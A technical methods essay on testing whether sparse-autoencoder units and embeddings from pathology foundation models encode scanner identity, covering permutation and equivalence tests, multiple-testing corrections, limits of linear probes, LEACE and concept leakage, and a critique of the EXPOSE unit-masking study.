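Shuffling individual patches would greatly understate how much scores vary by chance. In the example with 20,000 patches, the shuffled scores would have a standard deviation of 0.0035, so a real score of 0.52 would be more than five standard deviations above chance. Shuffling whole slides instead gives a standard deviation of about 0.025, which puts 0.52 less than one standard deviation above chance.

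The difference is even larger if the same patients appear in both the training and test sets. In *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018) classified brain recordings from ten people who saw faces and ten others who saw houses. The accuracy was 82.4%, against a nominal chance level of 50%. When they shuffled the labels between people but kept each person's recordings together, the accuracy still averaged 78.5%, because the classifier could recognise individuals. The 82.4% score was barely significant (p < 0.045).

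A study with very few patients can't produce a small p-value. With three patients per scanner, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest exact p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With four patients per scanner, there are 70 ways, and the smallest is 0.014.

If the scanners differ in their mix of patients, the researcher should shuffle the scanner labels within biological classes, such as diagnoses or groups of slides with similar shares of plasma-rich patches. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* does the equivalent for neuronal recordings by shuffling object identities separately for each of 23 image transformations.

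The average shuffled score may then be well above 0.50. In the eye-movement study, one measure still had an average AUROC of 0.71 after shuffling within computer programs, because it could still be used to identify the program.

### The equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, because its null hypothesis is that the score is at or above a tolerance. The researcher fixes the tolerance in advance, calculates a one-sided 95% upper limit for the score, and claims that the score is below the tolerance only if this limit is below it. With a cluster bootstrap, the limit is the 95th percentile of the resampled scores.

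The number of test slides for a tolerance 0.5 + δ is approximately

n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / δ²

if the true accuracy is 0.50 and the researcher wants an 80% chance of success. The value 1.645 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a tolerance of 0.55, this gives about 620 slides. A tolerance of 0.60 needs only about 155, and one of 0.52 needs almost 3,900. If the true accuracy is 0.52 instead of 0.50, showing that it is below 0.55 takes about 1,700 slides.

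Many studies use a two-sided version, which also has to rule out scores that are too low. In *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, two judges tried to tell artificial software bugs from real ones, and their accuracy had to lie between 0.45 and 0.55. *WitnessGym* notes that an interval that includes chance is not enough, and it uses positive controls to confirm that the judges could detect differences. Both judges passed on accuracy, but one judge's interval for an additional measure, AUROC, reached 0.5525, so equivalence failed on that measure.

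With 200 slides and the range 0.45 to 0.55, no score could pass the two-sided test. The margin of error on each side is 1.645 × 0.035 = 0.058, so even a score of exactly 0.50 has an upper limit of 0.558. *Classification testing* (2026) describes the general case, in which an estimate is too imprecise for any result to count as negligible. It takes at least 271 independent slides for any score to pass, and about 860 for an 80% chance of passing.

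Treating correlated patches as independent can produce a false pass. If a probe scores 0.54 on the 20,000 patches, this mistake gives an upper limit of 0.546, which is below 0.55. With the effective sample size of 400, the upper limit is 0.58.

### Justifying the tolerance

The tolerance should be based on the analysis that will use the units. Suppose a hospital wants to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in plasma-cell activation between two groups of patients. A balanced accuracy of 0.55 corresponds to a scanner shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, which could produce or cancel half of that difference. If the hospital can accept a shift of only a tenth of a standard deviation, the tolerance has to be 0.52. A patch-level tolerance may need to be stricter still if the hospital averages over slides, because averaging can make a consistent shift much easier to detect.

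Sample size should not determine what counts as negligible. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of language models, one comparison has a bound of ±15.2 percentage points because it uses fewer test items. The paper calls that result unresolved, even though the estimate lies inside the bound. It reserves "confirmed null" for a 196-item comparison that passed a test with a bound of ±4.5 points.

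If no tolerance is easy to defend, the researcher can report the smallest one that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for AUROC. For a probe with an accuracy of 0.53 on 200 slides, the upper limit is 0.53 + 0.058, so the data show an accuracy below about 0.59. Readers can then decide whether that is low enough. The same paper used more than 11,000 paired trials and notes that with so much data even a trivial effect differs significantly from chance. A significant scanner score of 0.505 may therefore be less of a problem than a non-significant 0.56.

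A result that passes the test might not pass with a narrower tolerance or on another measurement. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fixed a band of ±0.4 standard deviations before running a probe on a language model, and obtained an interval from −0.334 to 0.139. It calls the result a "bounded absence" and claims only that any effect is smaller than 0.4 on that instrument at that sample size.

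The choice of classifier also limits the conclusion. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) treats a trained classifier's AUROC as a lower bound on what the best possible rule could achieve. A high score therefore shows that the groups differ, but another classifier could exceed the upper limit on one probe's score.

### A null result with its resolution

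In *Seeing Beyond the Lesion*, Schnorrenberg, Ernsting and colleagues (2026) compared how well four pathology foundation models could identify brain diseases from reactive tissue, which lies near a lesion but contains none of it. They used 245 slides from 186 patients. None of the 48 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple tests. They note that 11 to 20 random splits per task are too few to resolve differences of the size they observed, and describe the result as "evidence of equivalence at that resolution", not as proof that the models are identical.

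Stating the resolution is good practice, but "equivalence" is too strong because the study did not include an equivalence test. On the task of distinguishing three types of glioma, the best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.581 and the worst had 0.437. A study that can't separate those two scores could miss a difference that matters in practice.

The study's check for an acquisition shortcut shows how wide the uncertainty can be. The two ways of obtaining reactive tissue gave slides of different sizes, so the check used a classifier trained only on the number of patches. For broad disease categories, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.782, almost as high as the best foundation model's 0.798. For the origin of metastases, it scored 0.186 (chance is 0.25), with a standard deviation of 0.094 over 11 random splits.

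The 11 splits reuse the same patients, so their scores are not independent. Ignoring this gives a standard error of 0.094/√11 = 0.028, which makes 0.186 look significantly below chance. When Schnorrenberg and colleagues compare models, they correct for the overlap by replacing 1/11 in the variance with 1/11 plus the ratio of test to training data, which is 1/4 here. The same correction gives this score a standard error of 0.055 and a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.31. Slide size could therefore predict the origin somewhat better than chance, even though the measured score is well below chance.

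### Testing many units

A researcher who separately probes each unit of a 3,072-unit SAE, like the one Le and colleagues trained, runs 3,072 tests. At the 5% level, about 154 units would appear to carry scanner information even if none did. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. With 200 slides, the correction raises the accuracy a unit must reach to be significant from 0.56 to 0.65. A unit with a true accuracy of 0.60 would then go undetected 91% of the time.

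Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged units, for example to 10%. The table shows roughly what to expect if 300 of the 3,072 units have a true accuracy of 0.60, the rest are at 0.50, and there are 200 independent test slides.

| Method | Scanner-sensitive units flagged (of 300) | Other units flagged (of 2,772) |
|---|---|---|
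| No correction, 5% level | 266 | 139 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 194 | 19 |
| Bonferroni correction | 26 | Fewer than 1 |

A permutation test can also correct for testing many units. For each shuffle of the labels, the researcher probes every unit and records only the highest score. A unit's corrected p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as high as its own score. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* uses this method to compare ten versions of a classifier. The method is less strict than Bonferroni correction when many units respond to the same thing, because the shuffles preserve the correlations between them. Ties between scores reduce the test's power, and *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (2026) recovers some of that power by using the second-highest scores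 to break the ties.

All these corrections reduce false alarms, so they make it easier for a unit to look clean. In the table's example, the Bonferroni correction would leave 274 scanner-sensitive units unflagged. A researcher who wants to call units clean should instead run equivalence tests. Those tests need correction too, because if 3,072 units all had a true accuracy of exactly 0.55, about 154 would pass an uncorrected test for being below 0.55.

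Whether the researcher has to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. To claim that all of five plasma-cell units chosen in advance are below the tolerance, the researcher can test each at the 5% level without correction, because every unit has to pass. Requiring all five to pass reduces power. With 620 slides, each truly clean unit has an 80% chance of passing, but all five pass only 33% of the time if the results are independent. A researcher who instead claims that some units in a large dictionary are clean has to correct for having searched many units, or confirm the selected units on new patients.

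## What a linear probe on single units can miss

A linear probe on one unit responds mainly to a shift in the unit's average activation. Testing more slides makes the probe's score more precise but doesn't change which kinds of difference it can detect. The third premise of the inference, that the probe would detect scanner information if it were present, can therefore fail. A scanner may change the spread of a unit's activations, or how two units vary together, without changing the averages. It may also shift the averages of hundreds of units by amounts too small to detect in any one of them.

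### A change in spread

Some concept scores are dense, meaning they are nonzero on almost every patch and can be negative. The raw output of a linear classifier for plasma cells is an example. Suppose such a score is normally distributed with a mean of 0 on both scanners, but a standard deviation of 1 on scanner A and 2 on scanner B, perhaps because B produces images with more contrast.

A random patch from B scores above a random patch from A exactly half the time, so the AUROC is 0.50. Logistic regression doesn't help either, because with equal means the weight that minimises its loss is zero, and the fitted probe gives every patch the same probability.

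A rule based on the absolute value of the score does much better. The two bell curves cross at −1.36 and 1.36, and scores near zero are more common for patches from A. Predicting A between those points and B outside them correctly classifies 83% of patches from A and 50% of patches from B, a balanced accuracy of 0.66. The AUROC of the absolute value is 0.70.

If a hospital flags every patch with a score above 2 as plasma-rich, it will flag 2.3% of patches from A and 15.9% from B, even though the average score is the same for both.

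Sparse units can have the same problem. Suppose a unit fires on 10% of patches from scanner A with an activation of 1, and on 5% of patches from scanner B with an activation of 2. Its average over a slide is about 0.1 on both scanners, so a probe on slide averages has an AUROC of about 0.50. But with 500 independent patches per slide, the unit fires about 50 times on a slide from A and 25 times on a slide from B. A probe on the number of firings would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.98.

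A fitted probe can miss a difference that the unit's own AUROC reveals. Suppose a unit's activation is always 1 on scanner A, while on scanner B it is 0 on 90% of patches and 10 on the rest. Both averages are 1, so logistic regression gives the unit a weight of zero. But a random patch from A has the higher activation 90% of the time, so ranking patches by activation gives an AUROC of 0.90 for scanner A. Calculating each unit's AUROC directly from its activations is therefore worthwhile in addition to fitting the probe.

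Adding inputs to the probe is an easy way to catch changes in spread. For a dense score, the researcher can add the square of the standardised score. For a sparse unit, the researcher can add the unit's firing rate on the slide and its average activation when it fires, alongside the overall average.

### Two units that reveal the scanner together

Suppose a plasma-cell unit and a lymphocyte unit each fire on half of the patches from each scanner. Scanner A blurs the two kinds of cell together, so the units always fire on the same patches. On the sharper scanner B, exactly one of the two units fires on each patch.

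| Plasma-cell unit | Lymphocyte unit | Share of patches from A | Share of patches from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Fires | 50% | 0% |
| Fires | Silent | 0% | 50% |
| Silent | Fires | 0% | 50% |
| Silent | Silent | 50% | 0% |

Each unit alone has an AUROC of 0.50. Fitting one logistic regression to both units doesn't help, because each unit's average is the same on both scanners, so the best weights are again zero. But the rule "A if the units agree, B if they disagree" identifies the scanner every time. A study that counts patches containing both kinds of cell would find them in half the patches from A and none from B.

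Real units would rarely be this extreme. If two normally distributed units have a correlation of 0.5 on scanner A and −0.5 on scanner B, the best rule predicts A when both are above average or both below. This rule is right two-thirds of the time. The probe can learn it if the researcher adds the product of the two standardised units as an input.

The second signal can also be the biological class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether shared image embeddings reveal sensitive facts about patients, and it gives an example that carries over to scanners as an extreme version of the false pass described earlier. If half the patches from each scanner are plasma-rich, and a unit fires on plasma-rich patches from scanner A and on all other patches from scanner B, a probe can identify the scanner perfectly from the unit, but only if it also takes the class into account.

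### Evidence from brain imaging

Brain imaging researchers have found that scanner information can survive a correction of means and variances. In *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021) analysed the thickness of 62 regions of the cerebral cortex in 505 people, 213 of whom had been scanned on Siemens machines. After removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis, they trained a random forest to recognise the Siemens scans. A random forest combines many decision trees and can use non-linear and joint differences.

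The median AUROC over 100 random splits was 0.89 on the uncorrected measurements. It fell to 0.66 after ComBat, the batch-effect correction that Spisak also tested, which adjusts the mean and variance of each region at each site. Chen and colleagues' own method, CovBat, starts with ComBat, then finds the main patterns in which regions vary together and adjusts how strongly each pattern varies at each site. After CovBat, the AUROC was 0.46.

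The drop from 0.66 to 0.46 suggests that covariance carried much of the remaining scanner information. A test of mean differences between manufacturers was still significant after ComBat, so ComBat may also have left some differences in the means. But that test is also somewhat sensitive to covariance, so its result doesn't prove that the means still differed.

Chen and colleagues simulated a cleaner case, with 250 people at each of three sites whose data had identical means and variances but different covariances. A random forest could still identify one of the sites, and ComBat made almost no difference. CovBat made the site much harder to identify, though it did not remove the effect entirely.

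The score of 0.46 doesn't prove that no trace remained. In the main analysis, CovBat used all 505 people before they were split into training and test halves, which can push the score below chance, as in the earlier example of a unit with equal averages on both scanners. CovBat also had little independent support at first. *Site effects how-to and when*, an overview of such corrections, counted only one main validation report.

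These studies show that joint traces occur in practice, and that matching each measurement separately can leave them in place. Because the studies used brain scans and a random forest, they don't show how often joint traces occur in pathology units.

### Many small shifts

A scanner can also shift many units slightly. Suppose scanner B raises each of 100 independent, normally distributed units by a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.1). The best balanced accuracy from one unit is Φ(0.1 / 2) = 0.52. Combining k independent units multiplies d by √k, so all 100 together have a d of 1 and a balanced accuracy of Φ(0.5) = 0.69. With 1,000 such units, d is 3.16 and the balanced accuracy is 0.94.

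Testing the units one at a time can mislead here even if every test is correct. With enough slides, a researcher could show that each of the 100 units identifies the scanner with an accuracy below 0.55, but all 100 together would still identify it with an accuracy of 0.69.

Finding the trace in single units also takes far more data. Detecting a true accuracy of 0.52 with 80% power takes almost 3,900 test slides, compared with about 40 for an accuracy of 0.69. However, the joint probe has to learn 100 weights from its training slides. If it weights each unit by the measured difference between scanners, its accuracy will be about 0.61 with 100 training slides per scanner and about 0.68 with 1,000. Training a joint probe on too few slides can therefore make a distributed trace look much weaker than it is.

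Correlations between units also affect joint accuracy. If the 100 units all shift in the same direction and each pair has a correlation of 0.1, their shared noise adds up and joint accuracy drops from 0.69 to 0.56. If half the units shift up and half shift down, the shared noise mostly cancels and joint accuracy is about 0.70. The one-unit scores are identical in both cases, so a researcher can't use them to determine how much the whole set reveals.

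In pathology, information about the scanner or the hospital is quite plausibly spread across many units, since whole embeddings often reveal either one almost perfectly. This is another reason to give the probe all the units that the later analysis will use.

### Why the probe's weights don't locate the trace

A unit's weight in a joint probe measures how much the unit helps in combination with the others, which can be very different from how much scanner information it carries alone. So even when a joint probe succeeds, the units with the largest weights may not be the ones that carry the scanner information.

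Suppose two units both follow the density of cells in a patch, which varies with a standard deviation of 1. Each unit also has noise of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Scanner B raises the first unit by 0.5 and doesn't affect the second. A linear probe for the scanner has a balanced accuracy of 0.60 on the first unit alone and 0.50 on the second alone.

The best linear probe on both units has weights in the ratio 1.01 to −1 and a balanced accuracy of 0.96. It subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels the cell density and leaves the scanner effect. The second unit gets almost as large a weight as the first, even though the scanner doesn't affect it.

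A probe can also give zero weight to a unit that shifts between scanners. Suppose two units have a correlation of 0.5 on each scanner, and scanner B raises the first by 0.6 standard deviations and the second by 0.3. The best weight for the second unit is zero, because its shift is what one would predict from the first unit's shift. A researcher who removed only the units with nonzero weights would leave the second unit in place, and it would still carry scanner information.

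The researcher can recover the shifts by multiplying the list of weights by the units' covariance matrix, calculated within each scanner and then averaged. In the first example, this turns weights of 1.01 and −1 into values of about 0.02 and 0, which correctly places the whole shift in the first unit. In the second, the values have a ratio of 2 to 1, the same as the shifts. Reporting each unit's own AUROC next to its weight is simpler and serves much the same purpose. Witte and colleagues rank units by their weights in a scanner classifier. This identifies units that help the classifier, but it may not rank them by how much scanner information each one carries.

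### Information that a given classifier can use

In all these examples, the scanner information is present but a particular kind of probe can't use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information in a way that depends on the classifier. Its motivating example is an encrypted message. In principle the message contains everything about the sender's plans, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns nothing.

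Let V be a family of classifiers, such as all logistic regressions. For a unit's activation U and the scanner S, the usable information is

I_V(U → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | U)

Here H_V(S | U) is the lowest average log loss that any classifier in the family can achieve with U as input, and H_V(S) is the lowest without U. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. If two scanners are equally common, the best a classifier can do without any input is to assign each a probability of 0.5, so H_V(S) is 1 bit.

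If V contains every possible classifier, this definition gives mutual information, the standard measure of everything U reveals about S. For two equally common scanners, a smaller family never gives more usable information than a larger one that contains it. If U and S are independent, the usable information is zero for every family, but zero for one family doesn't imply that U and S are independent.

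The score with standard deviations of 1 and 2 carries about 0.13 bits of information about the scanner, and logistic regression on the raw score can use none of it. If the researcher squares the score first, logistic regression can use all 0.13 bits. Squaring adds no information, but it puts the existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Xu and colleagues describe this as creating usable information through computation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures what is usable beyond some other variable. A within-class probe estimates this quantity with the biological class as the other variable.

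### From accuracy to bits

There is a simple relation between accuracy and information when two scanners are equally common. Let a be the accuracy of the best possible classifier of any kind. The total information is then at least 1 − H(a) bits and at most 2a − 1 bits, where

H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

To see why, suppose that for a given activation the more likely scanner has probability m. The best classifier picks that scanner and is right with probability m, so its accuracy a is the average of m over all patches. The remaining uncertainty about the scanner is H(m), so the information is 1 minus the average of H(m).

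The curve H bends downwards, so the average of H(m) can't exceed H(a). This gives the lower limit. H also never falls below the straight line 2(1 − m), which it meets at m = 0.5 and m = 1, so the average of H(m) is at least 2(1 − a). This gives the upper limit.

| Best possible accuracy | Least information (bits) | Most information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.029 | 0.20 |
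| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At an accuracy of 0.60, the information is lowest if the classifier is 60% sure about every patch, and highest if it is certain about 20% of patches and guesses on the rest.

A linear probe's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the best accuracy any classifier could reach from the units. If the probe's true accuracy is 0.60, the units carry at least 0.029 bits about the scanner. If it is 0.50, they may carry anything from nothing to a full bit. A pair of units that agree on one scanner and disagree on the other carries the full bit. An equivalence test that puts a linear probe's accuracy below 0.55 therefore doesn't show that the units carry less than 0.10 bits.

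### A new classifier after the first one fails

A score at chance is especially unreliable if someone adjusted the units to make the probe fail. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of Twitter messages while hiding the writer's race, which they inferred from dialect and location. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict race from the first network's internal representation, and trained the first network to make the adversary fail.

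After 50 rounds of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the representation and trained a new classifier on it, which reached 56.0% on the same data and 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training. With other tasks and attributes, new classifiers reached 57.3% to 63.1%, although the adversary was always near 50%.

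The new classifier had the same design as the adversary, a neural network with one hidden layer, so a more flexible probe can't explain the difference. The adversary was trained on a representation that kept changing to make its predictions worse, while the new classifier was trained on a fixed one. The adversarial training did remove some of the information, since a classifier trained on a representation learned without an adversary reached 64.5%. Using five adversaries at once brought the new classifier down to 54.8%, but none of the methods tested removed the information completely.

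Changing the classifier's design can reveal still more information. Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network and then tested them with other types. On three standard datasets, the protection worked well against the type used in training but failed against others.

Some pathology models are trained against an adversary that tries to predict the scanner. To check whether scanner information remains, developers need to freeze the model and train several new probes, ideally of different types and on new patients. They shouldn't report the adversary's final score as evidence that the information is gone, because the model was trained to make that adversary fail.

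### What LEACE guarantees

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, but a mathematical method does. *LEACE* (2023) presents a way to edit embeddings so that no linear classifier can use them to predict a chosen label. It relies on a proof that three statements are equivalent:

- The average embedding is the same for every class of the label.
- Every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with the label.
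- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss, which includes the loss used in logistic regression.

The method first rescales the embeddings so that they have equal variance in every direction. It then removes the directions in which the class averages differ (only one if there are two scanners) and undoes the rescaling. Among all linear edits that achieve the goal, this one changes the embeddings least. In a test on short biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict gender from the edited embeddings, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

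The guarantee holds only for linear predictors and only on the data used to calculate the edit. He and colleagues measured how much information can still be recovered where the guarantee doesn't apply. They applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs from four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, one attribute was to be predicted and the other hidden.

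| Classifier for the hidden attribute, after LEACE | Average AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, same data as the edit | 0.500 |
| Linear probe, new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The first row would be 0.500 no matter how much non-linear information remained, so it is not evidence that the attribute is gone. The gap between the other two rows is the clearest example here of how much a linear probe can miss. It is probably larger than it would be for a few SAE units, because these embeddings have 768 coordinates in which non-linear information can remain, and LEACE had, by design, removed the linear part.

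### How equal averages can create a trace within a class

Removing the overall difference between scanners can introduce a difference within each class. In the earlier false alarm, 60% of patches were plasma-rich at site A and 20% at site B. A unit that averages 1 on plasma-rich patches and 0 on all others would then average 0.6 at A and 0.2 at B, even though the scanner has no effect on it.

An edit could equalise the overall averages by adding 0.4 to every activation from B. Plasma-rich patches would then average 1.0 on A and 1.4 on B, and other patches would average 0 on A and 0.4 on B. Anyone comparing plasma-rich patches between the sites would find a false difference, even though the overall averages match.

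He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If the class and the label to be hidden are associated, no edited embedding can have equal averages across the hidden label's values, both overall and within each class, while the two classes have different averages. An edit that makes the overall averages equal across scanners must therefore either lose the linear information about plasma cells or leave a linear trace of the scanner within at least one class.

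They tested the consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the hidden label was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used for the edit. But within groups of patients with the same diagnosis, a small neural network or logistic regression, whichever did better in validation, still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771.

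LEACE also made the embeddings less useful for diagnosis, lowering a linear probe's AUROC for a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that equalises averages within each diagnosis lowered it only to 0.865. The tube remained about as detectable as after LEACE, at 0.767, because both methods remove only linear information about it.

### Leakage through soft concept scores

A concept bottleneck model first scores a set of named concepts, such as plasma cells or necrosis, and then predicts the diagnosis using only those scores. This design is supposed to limit the prediction to information about the concepts. But the scores are usually soft (probabilities rather than yes or no), and their exact values can carry other information, a problem called concept leakage.

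Suppose half the patches from each scanner contain plasma cells, and the model gives these scores:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma cells present | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Plasma cells absent | 0.05 | 0.20 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the model classifies every patch correctly, and its yes-or-no answers contain no scanner information. The soft scores identify the scanner perfectly, because scores from scanner A are always 0.45 away from 0.5 and those from scanner B are 0.30 away. A linear probe on the soft score would have an AUROC of 0.50, since the average score is 0.5 on both scanners. The second step of the model could use the scanner information if it were non-linear.

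*LEACE* notes that even after an edit has removed all linear information about a label, the probabilities from a linear classifier with several classes can leak that information to another classifier stacked on top. The edit's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and the two classifiers together are not linear. A concept bottleneck model has the same stacked structure.

The chest X-ray experiment shows leakage through a soft score. The collapsed-lung diagnosis alone predicts a chest tube with an AUROC of 0.886, because the two often occur together. On the unedited embeddings, the linear probe's soft score for a collapsed lung predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.909. As He and colleagues show, an AUROC above the 0.886 ceiling means the score contains information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. The excess is small, and most of the 0.909 comes from the association between the diagnosis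 and the treatment.

The same ceiling is useful when testing for scanner information. If 60% of patches at site A and 20% at site B are plasma-rich, the class alone predicts the scanner with an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.4 / 2 = 0.70. A plasma-cell score that predicts the scanner with an AUROC of 0.80 must therefore contain additional information about the scanner or the site. An AUROC of 0.65 doesn't rule this out, because the score could combine imperfect information about plasma cells with some information about the scanner or the site.

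Replacing soft scores with yes-or-no answers removes the leak in the table, but it also discards useful detail, such as whether a patch has a few plasma cells or many. It doesn't always work, because if scanner B lowered some scores from 0.55 to 0.45, the answers would still depend on the scanner.

### When a linear probe is enough

Despite these gaps, it makes sense to start with a linear probe because a more flexible probe needs more data. Xu and colleagues show that estimates of usable information have weaker precision guarantees when the family of classifiers is more complex. For five units, a linear probe has 6 parameters, and adding all squares and pairwise products raises this to 21, which is manageable. For a dictionary of 3,072 units, the same step raises it from 3,073 to about 4.7 million.

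A high score from a flexible probe can also be hard to interpret, because the probe may extract the information with a long calculation that no later part of the system does. The units do contain the information, but it may be irrelevant to a hospital that only averages or adds up the units.

Whether a linear probe is enough depends mainly on what happens to the units next. Suppose the later analysis calculates a weighted sum of k units:

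s = v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + v_k u_k

If scanner B shifts the average of each unit i by Δᵢ, it shifts the average of the weighted sum s by v₁Δ₁ + v₂Δ₂ + … + v_kΔ_k. If all the Δs are zero, the scanner can't shift the average of s, whatever the weights are. A linear probe tests for these differences in averages, so it suits a study that compares average plasma-cell activation between two groups of patients.

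This argument holds only if the probe uses the same units as the later analysis, all together and at the same level (patches or slides). If the mix of patients differs between scanners, the averages also have to match within each biological class. The argument covers only the average of s, but the number of patches a hospital flags above a cut-off also depends on the spread of s, as in the example where it flagged seven times as many patches on one scanner. A decision tree or neural network can also use products of units, which the argument does not cover.

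For a small set of units chosen in advance, a reasonable plan is to report the AUROC of each unit alone, a linear probe on all the units, and a second probe that adds their squares and products. The researcher can then use a random forest to look for differences that these would miss. The researcher should choose all these methods before seeing any scores and apply the same patient split and shuffled-label test to each probe.

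It also helps to check that the more flexible probes can detect a known change. The researcher can take slides from one scanner, assign half the patients to a made-up second scanner, and stretch those patients' activations around the mean by a factor of 1.5. For a normally distributed score, the best possible balanced accuracy is then about 0.60. If the extended probe stays at chance on this altered data, finding no difference between the real scanners can't rule out a change in spread of that size.

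## Whether encoded scanner information changes predictions

A probe measures what a new classifier could learn about the scanner from a model's units. A hospital also needs to know whether its existing diagnostic classifier uses scanner information. That classifier may not use information that a probe easily detects, or may depend on scanner information in units that nobody probed.

Suppose a tumour classifier takes two normally distributed units as input. The first averages two standard deviations higher in tumour than in benign tissue, and the scanner doesn't affect it. The second averages two standard deviations higher on scanner B than on scanner A, and tissue type doesn't affect it. A probe on the second unit identifies the scanner with a balanced accuracy of Φ(1) = 0.84.

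How much the tumour classifier uses the second unit depends on its training data. The table shows how a standard linear classifier (linear discriminant analysis) changes as a larger share of the training tumours comes from scanner B and the same share of benign samples comes from scanner A. The training set has equal numbers of tumour and benign samples. In the test set, tumours are equally common on both scanners.

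| Training tumours from scanner B | Test tumours detected on B | Test tumours detected on A | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 75% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 100% | 92% | 50% | 71% |

The scanner probe scores 0.84 in every row. In the first row, the scanner unit doesn't help find tumours, so the classifier gives it a weight of zero. In the second row, overall accuracy drops by only two points, but the classifier misses a quarter of the tumours in images from scanner A. Accuracy on each scanner is therefore more informative than overall accuracy.

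To test whether a model uses some information, researchers can remove it and measure how the output changes. The usual reference for this is the 2021 work by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, which introduced amnesic probing for language models. They removed linear information about a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal representation and measured how much its word predictions changed. They found that a probe's accuracy for a property was a poor indicator of how much the predictions depended on it.

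Testing whether removing scanner information changes predictions requires two checks. First, a new probe trained after the removal should fail to identify the scanner. If it succeeds, scanner information is still there. Second, removing the same amount of unrelated information should change the predictions less. Otherwise, the change could come from removing any information at all.

### Masking scanner-weighted units in EXPOSE

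EXPOSE is the closest pathology study to this design. Witte and colleagues wanted to predict whether prostate cancer would return within five years of surgery. They had 8,141 spots of tissue with aligned images from an Aperio and a 3DHistech scanner, and they split the patients into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train an SAE with 3,840 units on patches from both scanners, and average each unit's activations over a tissue spot.
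2. Train a linear classifier to predict the scanner from these averages. A positive weight points to the 3DHistech and a negative weight to the Aperio.
3. Rank the units by weight and mask the top k, which means setting them to zero. Witte and colleagues tried 13 values of k, from 2 to 3,500.
4. Train a linear relapse classifier on the masked units, using only Aperio images, and test it on both scanners and on four sets of images that no training step had used.

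They compared three rankings (most positive weight, most negative weight and largest absolute weight) and chose the most positive because it gave the most consistent results on validation patients. The table shows the AUROC for relapse, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five training runs.

| Test images | Original embedding | All SAE units | 256 units masked | 3,500 units masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
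| Aperio, as in training | 68.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| 3DHistech | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 69.1 |
| Second region of the prostate | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Thin sections | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Thick sections | 58.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Long staining | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 |

Masking 256 units raised the average over the two scanners by 1.18 points compared with the original embedding, but the SAE without masking already raised it by 0.93. Masking added only 0.25 points, less than the typical variation between training runs (standard deviation 0.3 to 0.4).

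Masking 3,500 units raised average accuracy on the four unseen sets by 0.75 points compared with the original embedding. This is weak evidence that scanner information had been reducing accuracy, because all four sets come from the Aperio, the same scanner that produced the relapse classifier's training images. The largest gain, 2.4 points, was on tissue from a second region of the prostate, which the laboratory cut, stained and scanned in the standard way. On the three sets with a change in preparation, the average gain was 0.2 points, and accuracy on thin sections fell by 1.9 points.

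The k of 3,500 is also the best of the 13 values on the same unseen sets, so the gain is probably overestimated. The benefit doesn't grow steadily with k. Masking 1,024 units gave an average of 60.2, below the 60.9 for all SAE units.

It is also unclear whether masking 3,500 units removes scanner information. If the ranking runs from the most positive weight to the most negative, the remaining 340 units are those that most strongly indicate the Aperio. Ranking by absolute weight would leave the 340 units with the least weight in the scanner classifier. On validation images from the Aperio, masking by absolute weight lowered the relapse AUROC from 71.5 to 68.8, while masking by signed weight left it at 71.4. Many units with very small weights may rarely fire, which could explain part of the drop.

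A simpler explanation for the gain on unseen sets is that a classifier with 340 inputs overfits less than one with 3,840. Masking 3,500 random units would test this. Witte and colleagues used a random-masking control only for how the embeddings cluster, so it doesn't show whether the choice of units matters for predicting relapse.

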